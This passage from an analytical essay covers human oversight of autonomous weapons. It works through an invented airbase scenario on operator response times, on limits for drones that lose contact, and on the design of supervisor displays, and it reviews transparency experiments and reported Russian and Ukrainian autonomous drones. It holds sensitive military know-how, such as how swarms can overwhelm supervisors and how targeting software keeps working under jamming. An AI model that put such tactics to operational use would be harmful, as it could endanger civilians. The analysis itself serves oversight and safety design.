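**Earlier warning** is the most attractive remedy because it doesn't change the weapon's speed. The display would have to show the fast object at 14 km instead of 8 km to allow a 40-second response. Radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so the radar would need about nine times the power, other things being equal, and hills could still hide a low-flying drone. The more powerful radar would also show more objects for the sergeant to check. A phone call is sometimes an easier way to get earlier warning. Even with the longer firing range, the flight list would give the sergeant at least 100 seconds' notice of a helicopter from the nearest hospital, provided the base updates it every two minutes.

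**Slower engagement** means holding fire for longer. If the system waited until the fast object was 2 km away, the sergeant would have 24 seconds, just over the median. But an attacking drone would then be 8 seconds from the base instead of 16, perhaps too close for a second interceptor if the first missed. No delay could allow for a 40-second response, because the object would reach the base 32 seconds after appearing.

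**Giving each person fewer systems or objects** usually requires more staff. Two sergeants could check four slow objects in 46 seconds by taking two each, but they would have to coordinate. When Adams and colleagues had both commanders share a swarm, one felt the workload had fallen and the other felt it had risen. The second commander cited extra talk in the room and difficulty working out who had caused events near the boundary between their areas.

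**Grouped decisions** let one command cover many machines. In an account from Oregon State University, Julie Adams compares the swarm commander to a quarterback choosing a play. But a commander who decides for a whole group can miss an exception within it. In one exercise, the software that assigned vehicles to tasks would pick real drones as readily as simulated ones. A mistake could have endangered the safety crew near the launch area, so a commander had to pick out simulated drones individually, and described the workload as "red lined". At the airbase, one veto for a group of ten drones and a helicopter would save the helicopter but let all ten drones through.

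**Narrower authority** means that the system fires by itself only where a mistake is unlikely, and needs approval elsewhere. The sergeant might have to approve launches at slow objects, for which there is usually time. The sergeant may still decide too late, but then a drone gets through, whereas under a veto the helicopter would be hit. An attacker who learns the rule will send slow drones, several at once if possible.

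The last option is to **admit that supervision is nominal** for a particular threat. The case for using the weapon then has to rest on limits set beforehand. Admitting this may cast doubt on the weapon's exemption from senior review, which gives project managers a reason to keep calling the supervision real. An operator who can't prevent the first shot might still prevent a second, but if the first could bring down a friendly jet, the weapon hardly fits the American definition of an operator-supervised weapon.

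### Can defence wait for people?

Some incoming attacks are too fast for a person to respond to. Lena Trabucco, an international lawyer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that requiring a person to approve each attack loses the advantage of autonomy, and that even a supervisor may be unable to keep up, especially with a swarm. At the airbase, if the sergeant had to approve firing at fast objects, most attacking drones would get through before the sergeant had decided. The approval rule is meant to protect other people, but it could lead to deaths on the base.

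Attackers can also choose how many drones to send. Morris and colleagues describe Chinese naval training against waves of attack drones flying very low. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) reports that writers in the Chinese military's newspaper have proposed winning through numbers, citing a rule that a force's strength grows with the square of its size. The airbase time budget allows individual checks on three slow drones but not four, so an attacker can make checking each drone impossible by adding one cheap drone.

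The best reply is that machines may have to fire first, but somebody still makes the judgment, either when activating the weapon or earlier. Trabucco largely agrees, and places human control in the weapon's design and in the decision to deploy it in a given place, as well as at the console. In her hypothetical example, a drone requests permission to strike a vehicle that will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone fires while the operator is still deliberating, and six noncombatants die. Fifteen seconds is less than the airbase sergeant's typical response time. Whoever allowed the drone to fire without an answer had in effect already made the decision, without seeing the vehicle or who was near it.

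The Pentagon seems to want both speed and control. A request for swarm technology reported by DefenseScoop calls for "minimal operator intervention" under "meaningful human command". The two are compatible if the commander makes most decisions before launch, but the commander must then already know whatever an overseer would otherwise have checked later.

The speed argument is convincing for fast attacks, but it doesn't justify removing people from decisions about slow ones. The sergeant has 80 seconds when an object approaches at 50 m/s, and a system can follow different rules for different speeds. Earlier choices about radars and staffing can also leave too little time, and a reviewer can question those choices.

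For fast objects, the base commander could responsibly authorise automatic fire only after making sure that no friendly jets would come within range. The sergeant would then have the more realistic job of watching for news that this assumption has failed. If a damaged jet has to return early and the tower calls five minutes before it arrives, the sergeant has plenty of time to switch off automatic fire, although the base will be more exposed until the jet has landed.

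## Set limits in advance for when the link is slow or lost

The time budget depends on the overseer being able to see what is happening and on a stop command getting through, but often neither is possible. Enemies jam radio signals and hills block them, so a drone that descends to attack may lose contact just when its operator most needs to see what is happening. Seawater absorbs most radio signals within metres, so underwater weapons have to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1.5 km per second. A question to a vehicle 30 km away takes 20 seconds to arrive, and the answer takes another 20. Crews sometimes choose not to transmit because a signal can reveal their position, and some weapons have no radio.

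The overseer of such a weapon has to exercise most of their control before activation, by limiting what the weapon can do while nobody is watching.

### Weapons that continue without contact

The best-established cases are drones that carry on towards a target a person has already chosen. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, Reuters, 2025) describes Ukrainian drones that lock onto the image of a target and keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. Ukraine has introduced dozens of such systems, some of them used in thousands of drones, and Russia also uses the technology. Russia's cheap Molniya drone works in a similar way, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Once the operator has locked onto a target, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without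 recognising what the object is. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version of the Molniya in September 2025.

Ukraine says that a human must make any decision to strike, but the human can choose the target fairly imprecisely. One Ukrainian pilot told Reuters that his guidance software had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and would adjust to a car even if he set the marker two or three kilometres away. If two cars were close together, it might be hard to tell whether the pilot or the software had chosen which one to strike.

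There is less evidence about weapons that find their own targets after contact ends, and most of it comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. The hardware provides firmer evidence. CSIS reports that V2U drones intercepted that June and July contained mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. If the recovered parts were complete, nobody could have steered or stopped the later drones in flight. The lack of a communication link doesn't show how they selected targets, and CSIS, which relies heavily on Ukrainian technical analysis, says only that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

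CSIS also describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as autonomous behaviour, but drones recovered over the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone apparently heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. After examining this wreck and others, Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) identifies the drone as a Molniya with an unencrypted Nvidia computer, so investigators may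 have been able to read its software. That would be much better evidence than a powerful chip alone, but the claim about target selection still comes only from the Ukrainian side.

Ukraine's own systems typically don't find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. However, Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) cites a Ukrainian ministry's account of long-range drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach and use AI to identify military equipment on video. If the software can redirect a drone to equipment that no operator picked, those drones are closer to the V2U than Ukraine's stated policy suggests.

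The technology has changed quickly. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that such drones generally still needed some communication with an operator. By July 2026, RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, reported that AI guidance removed the need for a link and that Russian jamming had failed to keep pace with Ukrainian drones. Jamming gives both sides a reason to build weapons that need no contact, so an overseer should plan for loss of contact as a normal condition.

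### How knowledge ages

Suppose the airbase commander sends an armed drone to search a valley for the trucks that launch attack drones at the base. Hills will cut the link when it arrives. Civilian vehicles enter the valley at an average of two an hour. (This mission and all its numbers are invented.) If the last picture showed no civilian vehicles, the chance that at least one has arrived since then is:

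chance = 1 − e^(−rate × age)

Here e is about 2.718, and the rate and age must use the same unit of time. Three minutes is 0.05 hours, so the rate times the age is 0.1 and the chance is about 10%. The chance is 39% after 15 minutes and 86% after an hour.

The relevant age of the picture is its age when the search ends. If the picture is 15 minutes old at activation and the drone then searches for half an hour, it is 45 minutes old by the end, and the chance is 78%. To keep the chance below 5%, the search would have to end within about 90 seconds of when the picture was taken.

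The formula assumes that vehicles arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate. There are several ways for this to fail:

- **The rate changes.** When a curfew ends, ten vehicles an hour might enter the valley instead of two. A picture only three minutes old would then be as unreliable as a 15-minute-old one was before.
- **Vehicles travel together.** Ten cars in a single convoy every five hours also average two an hour. The chance of an arrival within 15 minutes falls to 5%, but a mistake could then endanger ten cars.
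- **The attack affects traffic.** An explosion may make families flee through the valley and bring ambulances into it.

Vehicles also leave the valley, and if each one takes six minutes to cross it, the chance that any are there at a given moment never rises above 18%. This lower figure applies to a single strike at a known time. A drone that searches continuously could hit any vehicle that passes, so its overseer should use the higher figures.

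Information about the target also goes out of date. In the case Just Security describes, scouts saw the enemy tanks 20 minutes before the brigade launched its swarm. At 30 km/h, a tank could be anywhere within 10 km of where it was seen by the time of launch, and farther away when the swarm arrived. The area to search grows with the square of the delay, so doubling the delay quadruples the area.

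### Limits that can replace live awareness

The commander can't see into the valley during the search but can restrict what the drone may do there. Each restriction depends on knowledge that somebody has to obtain beforehand.

| Limit | What the overseer must know before activation | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Roads, homes and friendly positions inside it; how accurately the weapon navigates under jamming | A navigation error takes the weapon outside, or civilians come in |
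| Duration | How quickly traffic and the front line change | The situation changes sooner than expected |
| Target type | Which civilian and friendly objects look similar to the sensors; whether a target could stop being lawful | The enemy uses decoys or ordinary civilian vehicles |
| Number of engagements | How many real targets there are likely to be; whether several weapons share one total | The only permitted strike hits the wrong object |
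| Conditions for ending the mission | Which changes the sensors can detect | Commanders agree a truce, which no sensor can detect |
| Behaviour on loss of contact | How often contact fails and for how long; what lies along the route home | A brief interruption triggers the rule, or the enemy triggers it on purpose |

An area limit works only if the weapon can determine its position. The Ukrainian ministry says its drones navigate without satellite signals by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images. Snow or floods could make the comparison harder. If the position could be wrong by 500 metres, the programmed boundary should be at least 500 metres inside the intended one. The shape of the area can matter more than its size, because moving the boundary to exclude the valley's only road might remove nearly all the civilian traffic.

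A limit on target type can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose tests show that the drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 50 for a launcher. Over the 45 minutes, the chance that a civilian vehicle arrives is 78%, but the chance that the drone mistakes one for a launcher is at most about 3%. Over 20 such missions, the risk of at least one mistake rises to about 45%. If the enemy starts mounting launchers on farm trucks, the error rate might rise to one in five, which would raise the risk in a single mission to about 26%.

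The ICRC makes a similar comparison without numbers. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to recognise a type of military submarine, but a weapon designed to target utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit civilians fleeing in similar trucks.

Capping the number of engagements reduces the harm that one malfunction can do, but doesn't make the first strike more accurate. The Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a precedent. It exempts certain weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single object. The cap can fail in a swarm. If ten drones are each allowed one strike and cannot communicate, the commander has authorised ten strikes, even if there is only one launcher in the valley.

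### What should happen when contact fails

A weapon that loses contact can continue to a target a person has already selected, keep searching for new ones, circle while trying to reconnect, go home, or disable itself. None of these is always safe. A drone that goes home by a predictable route may lead the enemy to its launch site, and one that destroys itself may do so above a village. The overseer also has to decide how long an interruption must last before the chosen response begins. A two-second dropout shouldn't end a mission, but a two-minute one might justify ending it.

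The ICRC points to an early example of such limits in a 1907 convention, which required naval mines to become harmless when the user lost control of them. If the user cannot monitor and deactivate an autonomous weapon, the ICRC calls for it to have an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, plus a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose.

The choice is harder for a defensive weapon. If someone cuts the cable between the sergeant's console and the launchers at the airbase and the system stops firing, the base is exposed, and an attacker could cut the cable for that reason. If the system keeps firing, no one can veto a mistake. As a compromise, the commander could set a rule at dusk that for ten minutes after losing the console, the launchers may fire at fast objects from directions that are closed to friendly aircraft, but not at slow ones. Slow drones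 would still get through, but the sergeant would have time to reach another console, and the medical helicopter would be safe as long as the system measured its speed correctly.

### How to display old information

When the link fails, a display that leaves the drone's symbol at its last position is misleading because the position looks current. Suppose the drone in the valley last reported at 02:10, when it was searching, armed, and carrying 40 minutes of fuel. At 02:15, the overseer should see that the report is five minutes old and that "searching, armed" is the last confirmed state, which may no longer be true.

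The display should also show where the drone could be now. At 30 metres per second, it could have gone 9 km in any direction in five minutes. The programmed limits should keep it inside the valley, so the screen needs two outlines, one for where the drone should be and one for where it could be if the limits had failed. The second outline is important for warning friendly troops nearby. It keeps growing until the fuel runs out, when its radius reaches 72 km. (This ignores wind.)

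The display should also show whether the weapon has confirmed each command. If the overseer sends an order to abort at 02:12 and gets no reply, the display should read "abort sent, not confirmed". The overseer has to assume that the drone is still armed until it confirms the order or until its timer should have disabled it, though the timer may have failed. When delayed messages arrive, the display should show when the weapon recorded them, because the overseer can easily mistake an old report that has just come in for a current one.

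### Recording the commander's intent

Limits are easier to judge if the commander has written down the reasons for them. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for periods when people cannot intervene. It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide.

Before deployment, the commander would work through situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down events too fast to follow and speed up long, uneventful missions such as undersea surveillance. The directive would then record the weapon's capabilities, the conditions it needs, the authorised missions, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. During the mission, the weapon would compare its surroundings with the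 situations in the directive and keep a record to give the commander once contact returned. Like the logbook of the Bluebottle, an ocean surveillance vessel, this record could condense hours of uneventful travel and highlight changes.

For the valley, the directive might state that the commander expects no civilian convoys before dawn and would rather miss a launcher than risk hitting a bus. Writing this down would be better than leaving it in the commander's head, because a reviewer could then check the assumption against recent traffic, and an engineer could check that the software's settings match the preference.

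Devitt acknowledges a weakness in the medical model, which is that extensive evidence shows advance care directives have failed to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and planning conversations cannot cover every possibility. War is no more predictable. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind, and that its makers can limit it to functions for which planning is feasible. This is convincing for narrow missions, but a machine that can't deviate from its instructions also can't recognise, as a soldier might, that they have become absurd. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

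The comparison also fails on consent, because patients sign for themselves and commanders would be signing for other people. Devitt notes that commanders still face moral and legal risks, but the drivers in the valley face far greater ones. Because those drivers have agreed to nothing, the directive is closer to an order than to a contract.

The directive's conditions also depend on what the weapon's sensors detect, which can be wrong. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence when it has detected only cardboard cut-outs of wheels. Similarly, an instruction to stop when civilian vehicles appear won't protect a civilian whose car the software has mislabelled as a launcher. Devitt presents the directive as a way to set out and scrutinise the case for a use that people already consider justified. It is best used only for that, because it can't make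 up for knowledge that nobody has.

### Can knowledge at launch be enough?

People disagree about whether careful planning can satisfy duties that continue during an attack, such as the duty to call it off if the target proves to be civilian. The most permissive view is the Dutch "wider loop" approach, under which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini object in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that this approach helps little with targets that appear unexpectedly and is deeply problematic where civilians are present.

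They propose setting the required level of control according to the weapon's mission, location and behaviour. A person with a veto might be enough for a system defending an occupied site, such as the airbase. But they reject any weapon that selects and attacks targets after activation without further human involvement, so they would not accept the drone in the valley, however good the plan.

The ICRC takes a position between these. It holds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions, because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues. But its call for weapons to self-neutralise where the user cannot intervene leaves some room for weapons without a link, under strict limits. It also holds that the law may require an attacker to use a weapon that a person can stop, if this is feasible and would reduce the harm to civilians.

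Supporters of planning can reply that the alternatives may be worse. If jamming makes every link unreliable, the commander may have to choose between the drone, an artillery barrage across the valley and letting the launchers keep firing at the base. A drone with narrow limits might well endanger the fewest civilians. The argument is fair, but it depends on the commander having looked for other options.

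The answer for a particular attack depends mainly on these facts:

- whether a person chose the particular target, or only a type of target and an area
- how long the attack continues after the last reliable picture, and how often the surroundings change
- whether the target could stop being a lawful one in that time
- whether anyone could learn of a change by other means and still stop the weapon
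- whether a weapon with a working link, or another safer method, was feasible.

If a pilot locks a drone onto a tank and loses contact ten seconds before impact, what the pilot knew when contact ended is probably enough. With civilian traffic like the valley's, the chance that a new vehicle arrives in those ten seconds is about half a percent. Over the 45-minute interval in the valley, the chance is 78%. There, the drone also chooses the target, and nobody can call it back. The commander should at least get a newer picture, shorten the search and exclude the road. If a second drone could relay the signal from above the hills, the commander would find it hard to justify an attack without one.

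## Show the state of the weapon and its surroundings

Even with all ten items from the information list on the screen, the sergeant at the airbase could miss the one that matters. A designer has to decide which items stay in view all night, which appear when something changes, and which appear only when the sergeant asks for them.

### What appears, and when

Five things should never leave the main screen. The examples in the last column come from the airbase, apart from the Patriot case.

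| Always visible | What to show | The mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | What the system will do if nobody acts | Bringing Patriot launchers to "ready" without realising that one would fire |
| Authority to fire | Launchers able to fire, interceptors left, when the authority ends | Switching on a repaired launcher that can fire at once |
| Limits in force | Closed sectors drawn on the map, permitted targets | Believing that launches to the north need approval when they don't |
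| Link quality | Time since the launchers last answered the console | Trusting a calm picture that has frozen |
| Current target | The next object, the basis for its label, seconds to launch | Learning of a launch only when it happens |

The word "automatic" is a poor mode display because the operator has to remember what it implies. In the 2003 loss of the F/A-18, the danger came from automatic mode combined with ready launchers. A single line stating the combined result, such as "will fire unless you veto", spares the operator from working it out.

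Signal bars are a poor way to show link quality, so the console can instead send the launchers a harmless test message every second and show when they last replied. Sensor data and commands may take different routes, so a sensor picture that is still updating doesn't prove that a stop command would get through.

Other facts matter mostly when they change, such as when a camera fails, a label switches from "unknown" to "hostile", or the weather moves outside the operating limits. NASA's standard for human-system interaction, which Mavridou and colleagues used as the starting point for their taxonomy, lists notification of a mode change separately from the display of status. This makes sense because a person looking elsewhere will not see a word change on the screen. A notice should give the old and new values and who or what made the change. The sound can stop once the sergeant acknowledges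 the notice, but the fault should stay on the screen for as long as it lasts. Otherwise the next shift may never learn of it, as happened with the identification fault aboard the Gettysburg.

The display need not show camera images, an object's movement history, test records or maintenance data until the overseer asks for them. They should open beside the map and never cover it.

### What the weapon is doing, why, and what comes next

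*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, is the most widely used guide to what such a display should contain. It sets out what an operator needs at each of Endsley's three levels of awareness to understand an agent, meaning a machine that pursues goals with some independence. The airbase lines are invented.

- **Level 1** covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. "Next target: object 14, north. Launch in 60 seconds."
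- **Level 2** covers its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account. "Low, slow, no identification signal. North camera offline, radar only."
- **Level 3** covers what it expects to happen, how likely success is and how uncertain the forecast is. "Interception 2 km north of the base. Object could be a helicopter."

Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information, which need not build on one another as Endsley's do. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department, Bhaskara (2017) pointed out that nobody had tested this idea. At the airbase it would work only if the display showed how uncertain the forecast was. Without the warning about helicopters, the sergeant would see a target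 and a countdown, and the reason to doubt them would be in the level the designer had left out.

Under the model, operators' trust should match the machine's reliability, so a display that reveals unreliable software should lower their trust. Chen and colleagues sort the results by whether the machine was right and whether the person went along with it. For the sergeant, the two good outcomes are letting the system fire at a drone and vetoing a shot at a helicopter. The two bad ones are vetoing the shot at the drone and allowing the shot at the helicopter. A designer who asks operators only whether they like or trust the console does not learn how often each outcome happens.

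### What the experiments found

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, ran the experiment that supports the model best. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on missions, and for each mission a software agent recommended a main plan and an alternative. Everyone worked with three versions of the display, for eight missions each. The agent's main recommendation was wrong in three of the eight, because it did not take account of outside information such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Bhaskara gives the figures from which these rates come:

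| Display | Accepted the plan when it was right | Rejected the plan when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Workload and response time did not rise. The gain is large, but even with the fullest display people accepted almost one wrong plan in five. Mistakes were also easier to catch than they would be during a night at the airbase. People stay suspicious of an agent that errs in three missions out of eight, whereas the sergeant may go months without seeing a wrong label. The reasons on the display were always accurate, and participants received separate messages that could reveal the agent's mistakes.

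In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a base-defence task, which is closer to the airbase case, and examined response time, workload and whether people's trust matched the agent's reliability. Participants managed a team of vehicles with an agent's support, which is still a more active job than waiting to veto a shot.

The benefit of transparency seems to depend a good deal on the operator's job. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments published by January 2021, about half of them military. Where people judged an agent's proposals, transparency generally helped them accept good ones and reject bad ones without adding to their workload. Their responses were slower in one experiment, faster in two and unchanged in another.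 Where people supervised a machine and sometimes took over, the results also leaned towards a benefit. Where they only monitored, the results were unclear, and the single experiment that measured awareness, workload and performance together found no effect on any of them.

When the system is in automatic mode, the sergeant spends most of the night monitoring, the task for which the evidence is weakest. The evidence is stronger for having the sergeant approve launches that the system proposes, which is another reason to require approval for slow objects, which leave time for it.

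In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson report three experiments with licensed nuclear control-room operators. In two of them, the display showed the automation's activity beside the equipment concerned, with spoken and written messages. Operators responded faster, noticed more problems and reported less workload. In the third, software ran a plant start-up by itself, and separate screens showed its activities. The benefits disappeared, and operators detected fewer deviations than they did without those screens. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra screens drew attention away from the plant. The third experiment changed both the automation and the layout, so we can't tell which caused the decline, but a designer would be wise to put the reason for a hostile label beside the object on the map.

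Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether touch could help people monitor autonomous vehicles. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, 18 postgraduate students and research staff monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles closed in. They used camera views, a vest that signalled the direction of the danger with coded vibrations, or both. The code took some learning because, with the car, the vest vibrated only on the wearer's back, even for a vehicle in front. With the drone, self-rated awareness averaged 16.0 with cameras alone and 21.5 with the vest, whether or not the cameras were on. Only the combination significantly improved ratings of how well participants understood the situation. Workload did not differ significantly between the displays.

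These scores measure how aware people felt. Participants also reported the number, positions and order of the approaching vehicles, but the paper doesn't give response times or say how accurate those reports were. The vest may have mainly made people more confident. Participants never had to cope with a false or missing vibration, and each trial was short.

The small sample also weakens the finding of no significant increase in workload. By the paper's own calculation, the experiment had only a 39% chance of detecting a workload difference of the size observed, so workload may have increased without the experiment detecting it. The experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review had samples of 10 to 176 people. Some reported few or no statistics, which ruled out a more rigorous numerical comparison.

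Twelve of their 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the task, typically students or local residents. Non-experts may gain more than professionals from a displayed reason because they don't already know the rule, or less because they can't tell when the reason is bad. Professionals are harder to recruit, but van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested a collision-avoidance display on 34 ships' navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. For a weapon console, experiments on non-experts are good enough for choosing which designs to try, but not for predicting how many wrong launches a trained crew would stop.

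### Uncertainty or a plain verdict

In Mercado and colleagues' results, showing uncertainty raised the rejection of wrong plans from 67% to 81%, while the acceptance of right ones held steady. This is evidence against the worry that showing uncertainty might make operators veto shots they should allow. It does take up more space on the display and take longer to read than a simple label such as "hostile". *Intelligent Agent Transparency (2016)*, which evaluated a similar interface, found that people performed better when the display included uncertainty but seemed to find it less usable. Bhaskara notes that the paper did not report enough statistics to show whether these differences were significant.

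By contrast, Bhaskara describes an experiment by Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues in which people monitored a robotic squad member. Showing its predicted outcomes improved their understanding and their own predictions, but the improvement was no longer significant once the display added uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding uncertainty did not raise trust any further, which is not much of an objection to showing it if the aim is well-placed trust.

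The evidence leans towards showing uncertainty to someone whose job is to catch mistakes, but how it is shown matters. In another experiment Bhaskara reviews, by Julia Wright and colleagues, people guided a convoy with an agent's advice. Telling them why the agent recommended a new route, such as dense fog, made them less likely to accept bad advice. Adding the time of the report cancelled the benefit, apparently because they couldn't tell what an hour-old report implied. A screen that shows the age of data, such as "60 seconds old", should therefore also show what that age means, such as "too old to rely on".

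A percentage has the same weakness. "Hostile, 97%" might come from tests in which every camera worked, and the sergeant cannot adjust it for a missing one. From "Radar only, could be a helicopter", the sergeant learns what else the object might be and what to check. The warning should appear only where the alternative would change the decision, because a sergeant who sees it on every object will soon stop reading it.

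### Raw data or a fused picture

Fusion software combines readings from several sensors into one symbol per object. Without it, the sergeant would have perhaps 80 seconds to match radar echoes, camera images and radio signals by hand. For this reason, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in favour of simple, integrated graphics. More detail doesn't reliably help. In one of the experiments van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, showing people who monitored a robot the factors behind each item on the display did not improve their awareness.

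A single symbol doesn't show the operator whether three sensors agree or only one is working. Bhaskara relays an example from the researcher Joseph Lyons of a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can discount the result when someone has compromised the ground sensors. Puscas reports a similar objection from many specialists, who think a simple interface often hides a system's complexity from users without reducing it.

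Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment offers some support for showing raw data. Operators without the special screens had to infer what the automation was doing from the plant's readings, and they did no worse overall than operators with the screens. But they were licensed professionals reading familiar instruments, and none of these experiments directly compared raw with fused data for a weapon.

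A reasonable compromise is to keep one symbol per object and mark which sensors support it. Three small marks beside the symbol could stand for radar, camera and identification signal, with a cross through the mark for any missing source. Pressing the symbol would open the camera picture or the radar history. When two sensors disagree, the software should show the disagreement instead of averaging the readings.

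### How many alarms

Operators may miss a problem that triggers no alarm if they expect an alarm for every problem, and they start to ignore alarms after hearing too many false ones. Chen and colleagues borrow a distinction between compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is taking no precautions while it is silent. Designers have to consider both.

The conflict between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms is sharp when mistakes are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the airbase system labels 1,000 objects hostile in a year and five of the labels are wrong. A sensitive alarm catches all five but also sounds for 10% of the correct labels, so only about one alarm in 21 is real. A stricter alarm sounds for 1% of the correct labels, so nearly one in four is real, but it misses two of the five mistakes. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error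 only by increasing the other. Better evidence, such as a working camera or a list of flights, can reduce both.

Designers should also reserve sounds for events that require the sergeant to act now. A failed camera needs only a visible notice when the sky is empty, but it needs an alarm when an object is approaching from that side. Wang and colleagues cite driving research in which two-stage warnings improved awareness and reduced stress compared with a single alert. At the airbase, a doubtful object could first get a marker on the map, then a sound if the sergeant has not dealt with it. The sound has to come at least 40 seconds before launch, and preferably earlier, because one response in twenty takes longer than that. An alarm cannot give the sergeant that much time if the object allows only 16 seconds in total.

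Touch is worth considering when the overseer's eyes are busy. In Wang and colleagues' pilot tests, sweeping vibrations worked well for one hazard but confused people when there were several, so the final design used single taps.

Because people take silence to mean that nothing is wrong, the main screen must show when someone has muted an alarm or when the software behind it has stopped. For quiet hours, Puscas mentions a message that prompts the operator to check the system's status. This may help a little, though an operator can learn to dismiss the message without looking. A message that asked which sector has no camera would at least require a glance at the map.

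### When the display and the weapon are wrong together

Everything so far assumes that the display receives correct information, but the map, the label, the forecast and the alarm may all depend on the radar that the weapon uses to choose its target. If the radar data lead the system to mistake a helicopter for a drone, all four will show the same mistake. Their agreement may even reassure the sergeant, because they look like four separate pieces of evidence although they all come from one radar.

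The chance that two sources are both wrong is:

chance both wrong = chance the first is wrong × chance the second is wrong when the first is

Suppose that, with the camera offline, the system mislabels one helicopter in 20. A second screen fed by the same radar will be wrong every time the first is, so the chance stays at one in 20. If the flight list misses one helicopter in ten, for reasons unrelated to the radar, the chance that both fail is one in 200. If a shared cause, such as a network fault, makes the list fail in half the cases where the label is wrong, the chance is one in 40. (These numbers are invented too.)

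This affects how far the transparency experiments apply. In Mercado and colleagues' task, the information on the display was accurate, and the agent's mistakes came from facts that the display didn't show but participants could learn from other messages. The results therefore show that explanations help people who have another source of information, but not that they protect someone whose only source is the machine. Chen and colleagues count an operator who consults only the agent as highly reliant on it, even if the operator often rejects its advice.

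To check whether a source is independent, a designer has to trace its information to the origin. Even the control tower's screen may show the base's own radar, and a neighbouring unit may report an object to the north only because the airbase sent it the track a minute earlier. Better candidates are the ambulance service's flight list, a radio call to the aircraft, a guard with binoculars at the north fence, or a camera with its own power and cable. The weapon's own state also needs a second source, such as a lamp wired directly to the launchers' firing circuit, which would still work if the console software showed the wrong mode.

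The screen should show the independent source separately from the hostile label, so that the sergeant can see when the two disagree. A disagreement is a reason to pause and call someone, but it doesn't prove which source is right. The helicopter may be missing from the list, or an attacker may have sent a drone along the helicopter's route. Information from the independent source also has to reach the person who decides, which may not have happened aboard the frigate Sides in 1988.

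### The airbase screen, before and after

In a hypothetical case, a medical helicopter is 5 km north of a base at two in the morning, flying towards it at 50 m/s, and the weapon will fire when the helicopter is 2 km away. The hospital's flights are now on a list, but in the bad version of the operator's console, that list is on another computer. The console shows a large map, a green banner and a column of forty recent messages, one of which reports a camera fault.

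| Part of the screen | Bad version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Mode and authority | "SYSTEM NORMAL", with "AUTO" in a corner | "Automatic: fires unless you veto. Four launchers ready. Ends 06:00." |
| North sector | Looks like every other sector | Shaded, with "No camera since 01:10. Radar only." |
| Limits | On a settings page | Closed sectors and the 2 km firing line drawn on the map |
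| Helicopter | Red diamond, "HOSTILE 97%" | "Object 14: labelled hostile because low, slow, no signal. Could be a helicopter." |
| Known flights | On the other computer | Blue line from the north, "Medical flight, due 02:05. Ambulance service, updated 40 seconds ago." |
| Next launch | Appears when the interceptor leaves | "Fires at object 14 in 60 seconds", counting down |
| Link | Four green bars | "Launchers answered 1 second ago" |
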